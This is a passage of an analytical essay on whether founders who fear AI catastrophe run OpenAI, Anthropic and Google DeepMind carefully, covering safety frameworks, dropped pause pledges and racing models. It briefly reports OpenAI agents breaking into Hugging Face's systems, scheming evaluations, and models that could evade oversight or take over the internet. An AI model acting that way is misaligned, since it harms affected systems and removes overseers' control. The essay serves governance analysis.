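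The lawsuit made public a 2017 email that Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote on behalf of himself and Brockman. Sutskever warned Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control over AGI. He also told Altman that they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk left in 2018 after failing to win over the other leaders, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

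### Whose imprint?

The founders broadly agreed that AGI could be disastrous, but they fell out over who should control the company that built it. A shared fear of extinction doesn't settle that question. It may even make the quarrel worse, because someone who believes the wrong owner could ruin the world has a strong reason not to give way.

OpenAI is a better test of imprinting than xAI because Musk has left OpenAI but still runs xAI. He gave OpenAI money and a nonprofit structure, but the nonprofit survives only as a foundation alongside a large business. Sutskever and John Schulman, another co-founder, left in 2024. Altman remains, and because he has power over releases, much of OpenAI's conduct may reflect what he wants today.

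The founders' most likely lasting influence on OpenAI is the belief, written into the 2018 charter, that the company has to build the most advanced AI to shape how AI turns out. That belief has survived Musk's exit, the restructuring and the arrival of well-funded competitors. But it has also been very good for business, so it might have survived without the founders' influence. Keeping the promise to stop competing with a careful rival would be much stronger evidence of that influence, because OpenAI would have to give up a great deal. The promise is still on the company's website, but OpenAI has yet to act on it.

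## Anthropic: high stated risk, relatively strong practice and a fast pace

Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. He has been more willing than Altman to put a number on the risk. In a podcast interview in October 2023, he gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether through models misbehaving or people misusing them. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly".

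Neither figure is an estimate of human extinction. He also described the event more vaguely in 2025 than in 2023, so his move from a range to the top of that range doesn't show that he became more worried.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development has fixed odds, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He argues that the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices could make it very small. If so, his figure of 25 per cent is partly a forecast of how people will behave, including people at Anthropic. That helps explain how he can give such odds and keep building AI.

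### How the safety levels work

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

The original policy consisted of if-then rules. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Level 3 includes tighter control over who can use the model, better protection against theft, and classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions from users and dangerous answers from the model. Anthropic (2026) reports that it first applied level 3 in May 2025. The company left level 4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what much more capable models would require.

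These rules affected what Anthropic did. Some of its models came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it, and the company says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. xAI, by contrast, published Grok 4's biology scores only after releasing the model.

A responsible scaling officer oversees compliance with the policy, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. An outside reviewer checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The review is a useful check on policy–practice decoupling, but not on means–ends decoupling.

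Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index, but with only a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety. One reviewer praised its tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself and whether it schemes, or pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute also credits Anthropic with strong "elicitation", which means working hard to bring out everything a model can do. Without it, a dangerous model can look harmless. But reviewers found no independent audit of these tests, and one called the company's plan for controlling more powerful AI "sensible but entirely inadequate".

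### The restricted release of Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic limited who could use it. In June the company released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public.

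Anthropic's written policy probably didn't force this decision. Williams and Freund note that the company had removed cyber operations from the policy in February, six weeks before the Mythos assessment. Even the older versions listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment. So Anthropic seems to have been more careful in practice than its own rules required, which is the reverse of decoupling.

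Self-interest pointed the same way, since Anthropic would have shared the blame for any wave of break-ins.

Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. It was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When reporters asked Amodei about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he maintained that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. But he admitted that he didn't know how the military had used the system, and limits on use are hard to enforce if the company can't see what the customer is doing.

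### What happened to the pledge to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic also wrote that the levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained this promise, describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

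The commitment was never quite unconditional. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A footnote in the second version widened this exception a good deal, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's framework now allows much the same.

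Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models; "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | No pledge to pause; Anthropic will "strive to advance these recommendations" for the whole industry |
| Competitors are less careful | Start with strong safeguards and lower them if competitors lack equivalents | Start with weaker future safeguards and add to them if competitors do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
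| Theft of a model by a hostile state | Anthropic's own commitment at higher levels | Recommendation for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Written case that the risks are acceptable, once a model can do a junior researcher's job | Higher threshold, with a written case only recommended |
| Public reporting | Model cards | Also a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

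Anthropic didn't remove any safeguards already in place. It promised to keep level 3 protection for models that pass its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is similar. The weakening affects future models, the ones Amodei fears most.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but the thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can't confidently say they are safe, but the results don't prove they are dangerous. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report from RAND, a research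 institute, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The company also argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

The vagueness of the tests is an odd reason to drop a pause, because caution is more valuable when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's argument makes more sense as a point about persuasion, because ambiguous results are unlikely to convince a rival to stop. The old policy also gave staff an incentive to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, since crossing one could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a halt.

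Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under the old one and would have been tempted to use the exception and play down the extra risk. They think it is better for the company to admit the constraint and publish more. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a critical risk report won't cause the outcry that breaking a public promise would have.

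Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter on the post recalled conversations in which Anthropic employees never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the thezvi blog, thought that openly breaking a commitment showed more integrity than quietly breaking it later.

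The admission was honest, but it confirmed that the promise had been weaker than people believed. The index's reviewers want Anthropic to restore the promise, and one thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had instead endorsed a pause that would take effect only if well-resourced labs in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that outsiders could verify. The Future of Life Institute complains that nobody has defined what would trigger or end such a pause.

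### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

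Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, said both companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

A former Anthropic employee who worked on pretraining told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, so he no longer gained if the company's value rose. He therefore had no financial reason to talk about doom to make Anthropic sound powerful, as employees are sometimes suspected of doing. This doesn't show that he was right about the danger, but his job had put him in a good position to see how fast the company was moving.

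Anthropic's head of alignment shared some of the resigning researcher's concerns. According to the AI-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), the head of alignment admitted that the company has no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI, which means making it act as people intend.

Amodei published an essay four days after the resignation, the closest Anthropic has come to a reply. He agreed with Coxon that AI companies were moving too fast, but said Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit".

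### What the September essay asks for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was alarmed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

He was also alarmed when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that in 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally badly aligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every leading lab should act as if this one had happened to it.

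Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone effectively. Studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable explanation for his change of mind, but it also implies that delay is most useful when labs have the most to lose to competitors by delaying.

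His plan has three parts:

- Each leading lab should give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because agreements between competitors can break the law.
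- The United States and other democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying what those governments do.

The evaluators are the only measure Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. Evaluators could make a slowdown easier to verify, but they don't cause one. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he wasn't promising a pause.

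By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is a real concession, because the evaluators may see problems that Anthropic would not publish.

### Is the safety talk a smokescreen?

Some critics suspect that the warnings serve Anthropic's business. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that the company was restraining its own development. He quoted the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were panicking about cheaper rivals before going public, and that they wanted the government to ban open-source competitors in the name of safety.

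Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its own stock-market listing while Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for everyone. Karpf argues that even if Amodei is sincere, he shouldn't have so much power over who sets the pace of frontier AI development.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept warning about AI and supporting regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. In his November sequel, he added that the company had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The lost Pentagon contract is one example that outsiders can check.

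Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before he had a company to protect, which also counts against the smokescreen theory. McNamee has a better case about the proposed remedies, since compliance costs can hurt a small company more than a rich one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China, whose labs release many of the cheap models that compete with Anthropic's. Someone who sincerely feared an authoritarian government with powerful AI would support them too, so his support doesn't establish his motive.

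### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

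Anthropic had taken a narrower position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that any federal override should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

Amodei's November essay goes further than the leaked draft on all three complaints. He wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test the most capable models. He wants the government to be able to use a defined administrative process to block releases, and even training, that pose an unacceptable risk. Unlike OpenAI, he wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they complied with AI legislation.

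These proposals would answer most of the advocates' criticism if Anthropic wrote them into its proposed legislation. So far they are an outline in an essay, and the bill Anthropic privately showed lawmakers was weaker.

### Care per release and pace of releases

A lab can test each model carefully and still add a lot of risk by releasing many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one lab releases two models a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A more careful lab halves the risk per model but releases six a year. If the risks are independent, the first lab has about a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that year (1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.020) and the more careful lab about 3 per cent (1 − 0.995⁶ ≈ 0.030).

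Speed also makes careful testing harder. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn whether its models were dangerous in biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had released at least three powerful models that year, including the restricted Mythos. Those releases don't contradict the September essay, because Amodei wrote it later and said he had changed his mind over the preceding months. Anthropic's conduct after the essay is a fairer test. In November it released two more models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On November 19 it completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

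Eleven days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft before it began. He said no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic chose to delay on its own, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause.

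*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. The wait addresses the use of powerful models inside the company, which restricting public release does not. However, Amodei suggests that the law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's.

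The two measures may slow progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
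| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months before AI research is fully automated |

The six-week delay gains so little time because research continues during it. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and he wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a delay that erases much of a company's lead may give the world only a few extra days.

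One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining its latest models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, though the embedded evaluators might. Another commenter thought someone inside the company would expose a fake delay.

Anthropic's safety practice has serious weaknesses, but its pace of development conflicts more with Amodei's warnings. He believes AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, yet Anthropic helps set that speed. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead a "race to the top" on safety, and that this encourages others to join both races.

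Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's old policy required a pause if safeguards were missing. He now wants the government to block the training or release of models that reach dangerous thresholds without better safety and security, which is close to the rule Anthropic dropped for itself in February.

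## Google DeepMind: worried founders inside a larger company

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. If the lab is less careful than its founders' fears suggest it should be, the reason may be that Google makes the decisions. Amodei, by contrast, could delay Anthropic's next model because he runs the company.

### How worried are Legg and Hassabis?

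Hassabis and Legg got to know each other at a lecture Legg gave on AI safety. He predicted that by about 2030 AI systems would be smarter than people, have their own goals and perhaps start to threaten humanity, according to the interview *The many challenges of AI safety*.

In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg said that the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate. This range is so wide that it is barely an estimate, but even 5 per cent is alarming.

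Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk but won't give a figure. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he called it "nonsense" to put a probability on the danger when experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely. He did say the risk is "non-zero" and that people should prepare even if it is fairly small. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* reports that he used both "nonsense" and "non-zero" in another interview. "Non-zero" commits him to very little, since even one in a billion is non-zero. But he has a good reason for not guessing, and his refusal doesn't show that he worries less than Amodei.

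He is more definite about nearer dangers. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he argued that AI becomes harder to keep safe as its development becomes more of a race. Ten months later, he said AI-enabled cyberattacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025).

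Neither Legg nor Hassabis can regard the danger as remote. At the end of 2011, Legg thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, and the mean of his forecast was 2028. In an August 2026 message to his staff, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis said he felt AGI was "close at hand".

### What the founders asked of Google

The founders attached two safety conditions to the 2014 sale. Google was not to use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, and an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership was to oversee the technology.

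DeepMind's early attempt at outside oversight went badly. It held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman among the guests. According to *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. Musk helped start OpenAI, which became DeepMind's rival.

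Between 2016 and 2019 Hassabis fought privately for an independent safety board, an effort known as Project Mario. The lab's leaders also proposed a partial spin-out from Google and a legal structure like a nonprofit's. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind, according to a Verge report quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*.

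Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's founders had asked for overseers who didn't answer to Google. Instead, Hassabis told his staff on a video call that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review their work. Suleyman had a seat on the board, but he had moved to Google by then, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*.

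The ban on military use lasted longer. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That April, TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* described the pledge Hassabis had extracted as "no more", because Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. A year later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

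Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that more than 580 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider the deal. Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after arguing against it inside the company for months. A group of London staff had already begun trying to form a union.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

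Google DeepMind published its first safety framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024. Hassabis and Legg were among the leaders who directed the work. The framework introduced Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the highest threshold for AI research when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

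Staff test a new model before its first release outside the company. They set an alert below each critical level, so that it should trigger before a model becomes dangerous. If a model triggers an alert, they work out how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. For a model that has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Google can release the model only if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the argument.

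The framework has changed a good deal in two years.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | Who approves | Misalignment and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "Put on hold" deployment or development, or add other protocols | Nobody named | Misalignment left for later versions |
| 2.0, February 2025 | The response plan "may involve" a hold | Bodies such as three named councils | Automated monitoring of the reasoning of models that could undermine human control |
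| 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a hold | "The appropriate governance function" | Safety case before large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research thresholds; misalignment section "illustrative only" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No mention of a hold | "The appropriate governance function" | Risk assessments for models that might evade basic oversight; approval before their high-risk internal use |

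### What remains of the pause

The original commitment let DeepMind choose "additional protocols", such as more precise tests, instead of a hold, so it was never a plain promise to stop. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) made the hold only one possible response, and seven months later it had removed the hold.

The Future of Life Institute reports that one reviewer for the AI Safety Index concluded that the company had "effectively voided" its pause commitments. That is slightly too harsh about releases, because under its own rules Google still can't release a dangerous model if the approving body rejects the safety case.

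The criticism is much stronger for development. Google can keep developing a model that would help with a biological attack before it has any safeguards against misuse, provided that it protects the model from theft. It can judge that protection adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google may also count a competitor's weak safeguards in favour of releasing a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made allowances for careless rivals too.

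Google has also dropped some of the numbers. In 2024 the lower threshold for AI research gave a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress as an example. The next version had a twofold speed-up in AI progress, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The first version also set a testing schedule, with new tests for every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. Google now tests before a model's first release and again when it judges a later version meaningfully more capable.

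The rules on misalignment, which come closest to addressing Legg's old fear of machines with their own goals, have improved. Version 3.1 adds a threshold for a model that is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out its undermining human control. Google promises to reassess such a model periodically and, if internal use is too risky, to add safeguards such as monitoring its reasoning. It also requires approval before staff use the model for high-risk work, such as automating AI research or building internal security systems. Rules on internal use are the ones relevant to an accident like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

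*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes this version's earlier thresholds and tighter security. But the reviewer calls the definition of the new misalignment threshold "notably vague" and can't tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

### Documentation for Gemini

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. It said the release was experimental and a card would follow when the model became generally available. A short card came out about three weeks later, in mid-April, and a more detailed one in late April.

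The explanation is weak because calling a model experimental doesn't make it less capable, and people were already using this one. A dangerous model released as experimental might also have escaped safety review, because the framework then in force required Google to approve a safety case only before "general availability". Google closed most of this gap in September 2025 by extending the requirement to external releases in general. Since April 2026 it has allowed itself to skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, which is much easier to defend.

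The delay was shorter than xAI's for Grok 4, and Google later published far more about its tests than xAI did. In the summer 2026 index, reviewers found Google's model cards slightly less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but far more detailed than most companies'. They also found no formal audit of Google's safety tests, and noted that the company offers to pay its outside testers, as OpenAI does.

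Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 for release the following month but still hadn't released it in early August. Google said it was testing the model, but three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had fallen behind because it had neglected coding. A delay caused by falling behind isn't a safety measure, even if it gives testers more time.

### Who can stop a release?

The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives. It recommends clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and independent audits.

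Google's own documents support the finding. In February 2025 the company gave three examples of bodies that would approve a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It did not mention the 2021 ethics board, and by September it had removed the councils' names. The governance section added in 2026 refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but the GovAI reviewer points out that it doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The reviewer also noticed that the document now uses "Google" where earlier versions used "Google DeepMind".

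Google may have an internal council with real power, but outsiders can't tell whether a committee, the head of DeepMind or Pichai has the final say on safety. At OpenAI, they at least know that Altman can overrule his safety advisers.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff that day that he wanted more time to "focus on the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took charge of Gemini and reports to Pichai. Several engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one said that reporting lines had been shifting away from Hassabis for a while. Google disputes this and says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

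### Unwilling or unable

A founder who fears catastrophe may run a careless lab because he won't pay for precautions, or because someone above him won't let him take them. DeepMind's failed bid for independence is good evidence of the second explanation. Hassabis spent years asking for a board that could restrain Google. Google refused, which left him without the authority he would have needed to insist on other precautions later.

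It is less clear whether Google's ownership explains the military work. Google broke a condition that Hassabis had set, but he co-wrote the company's February 2025 blog post about the revised principles, so he at least defended the change in public. He may have changed his mind or decided that he could do more good by staying. Altman and Musk control their companies, so pressure from a parent company can't explain why OpenAI and xAI signed similar classified deals with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to drop its limits.

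It is even harder to blame Google for the weaker pause. Hassabis helped direct the framework that contained it, and he was still DeepMind's chief executive when each later version came out. There is no public sign that he objected to the change. Google's executives might have demanded it, or DeepMind's own leaders might no longer have wanted to be bound.

A rich parent company does not always push a lab to hurry. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without it because it has its own chips, cloud business and popular products. An independent DeepMind would have had to get the money for its computing power from other investors, who might have been less patient than Google.

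Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other labs joined. As of August, Pichai and Kavukcuoglu would have to carry out that pause. In the message announcing Hassabis's new role, Pichai told staff, "We have to accelerate all this work". Kavukcuoglu called for "absolute intention and velocity" in a memo, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

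## Can a founder who fears catastrophe have good reason to race?

A founder who believes AI could kill everyone could decline to build it, but Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all decided to build it. That can be reasonable, but a good reason for starting an AI company isn't a reason for skipping its safety tests. Founders often defend how carefully they build AI with arguments that only support the separate decision to build it.

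### The argument for entering

The usual argument for entering the race has three premises: somebody will build powerful AI anyway, the founder would build it more safely than the others, and it matters who builds it first. If all three hold, a worried founder who stays out leaves the work to more dangerous people.

The claim that somebody will build it anyway comes true partly because people act on it. Musk helped start OpenAI because he feared AI, Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk later started xAI. Each new lab added a competitor and gave the next founder better grounds for saying that AI was coming regardless. Now that several rich companies are trying to build it, the claim is easy to believe. But even if AI is inevitable, a new entrant that brings its arrival forward leaves less time for safety research.

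Any founder can believe their own lab would be safer, but they can't all be right. Outside graders rate xAI well below the three labs Musk wants to catch on safety. Good initial intentions also may not survive competition, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened earlier promises about pausing.

Being first matters only if the lead is long enough for the winner to influence what happens next. A careful lab that wins by two months may just own the first of several dangerous systems.

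Amodei's own case for Anthropic depends less on winning. He argues that a careful company can lower the total risk by making its rivals more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

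This mechanism is plausible, and other companies did adopt safety frameworks after Anthropic published one. Mowshowitz likes it too, but worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead rivals about what recruits value. He also thinks Anthropic sets the "top" far too low. Bad examples can spread the same way, and one reviewer for the AI Safety Index thought this had happened when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

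Amodei accepts part of the objection about speed. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". So Anthropic could make every other lab somewhat safer and still leave the world with less time.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on each premise. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is r = 0.30 if a rival builds powerful AI first. A worried founder can stay out of the race, start a careful lab, or start a careless one. The careless lab moves faster, so it is more likely to build powerful AI first, but its AI would be more dangerous than the careful lab's.

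| Founder's choice | Chance of winning | Risk if the founder wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | n/a | 0.30 |
| Enter with a careful lab | w = 0.3 | m = 0.15 | 0.255 |
| Enter with a careless lab | w′ = 0.5 | m′ = 0.25 | 0.275 |

For the careful lab, the total risk is 0.3 × 0.15 if it wins plus 0.7 × 0.30 if the rival does. In general, if w is the founder's chance of winning, m is the risk from the founder's AI and r is the risk from the rival's, the total is wm + (1 − w)r, or r − w(r − m). The founder therefore reduces the risk by w(r − m), the chance of winning multiplied by how much safer the founder's AI is than the rival's.

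Carelessness gives a lower total than care only if it produces a bigger reduction:

w′(r − m′) > w(r − m)

Here the right side is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 and r − m′ is 0.05, so w′ would have to exceed 0.9. Cutting corners would make the world safer only if it raised the founder's chance of winning from 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

But even the careless lab does better than staying out, at 0.275 against 0.30. A founder who asks only whether quitting would be better can truthfully answer no and never notice that being more careful would have been better still.

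These results assume that entering doesn't affect the rival. If the new competitor makes the rival hurry, the rival's risk, r, goes up. The careful lab does more harm than good if it raises r from 0.30 to above roughly 0.364, because 0.045 + 0.7 × 0.364 is about 0.30. For the careless lab the limit is 0.35, so an increase of five percentage points cancels the benefit.

The example also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that both labs finish within months of each other, and that either system could cause one independently. If the careful lab enters, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.70 × 0.85, or about 0.41, compared with 0.30 if it stays out. Its entry therefore increases the overall risk unless its influence cuts the rival's risk from 0.30 to below about 0.18. That is a large reduction to expect from a race to the top, and the labs'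 close finishes on public tests make this version at least as realistic as the one with a single winner.

### Why labs that all fear disaster may still cut corners

In the worked example, the founder chooses how careful to be and the rival does not respond. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses what happens when every competitor chooses at once.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

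A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating an equally careful rival is worth se, so it gains seε/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now riskier by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams take every precaution.

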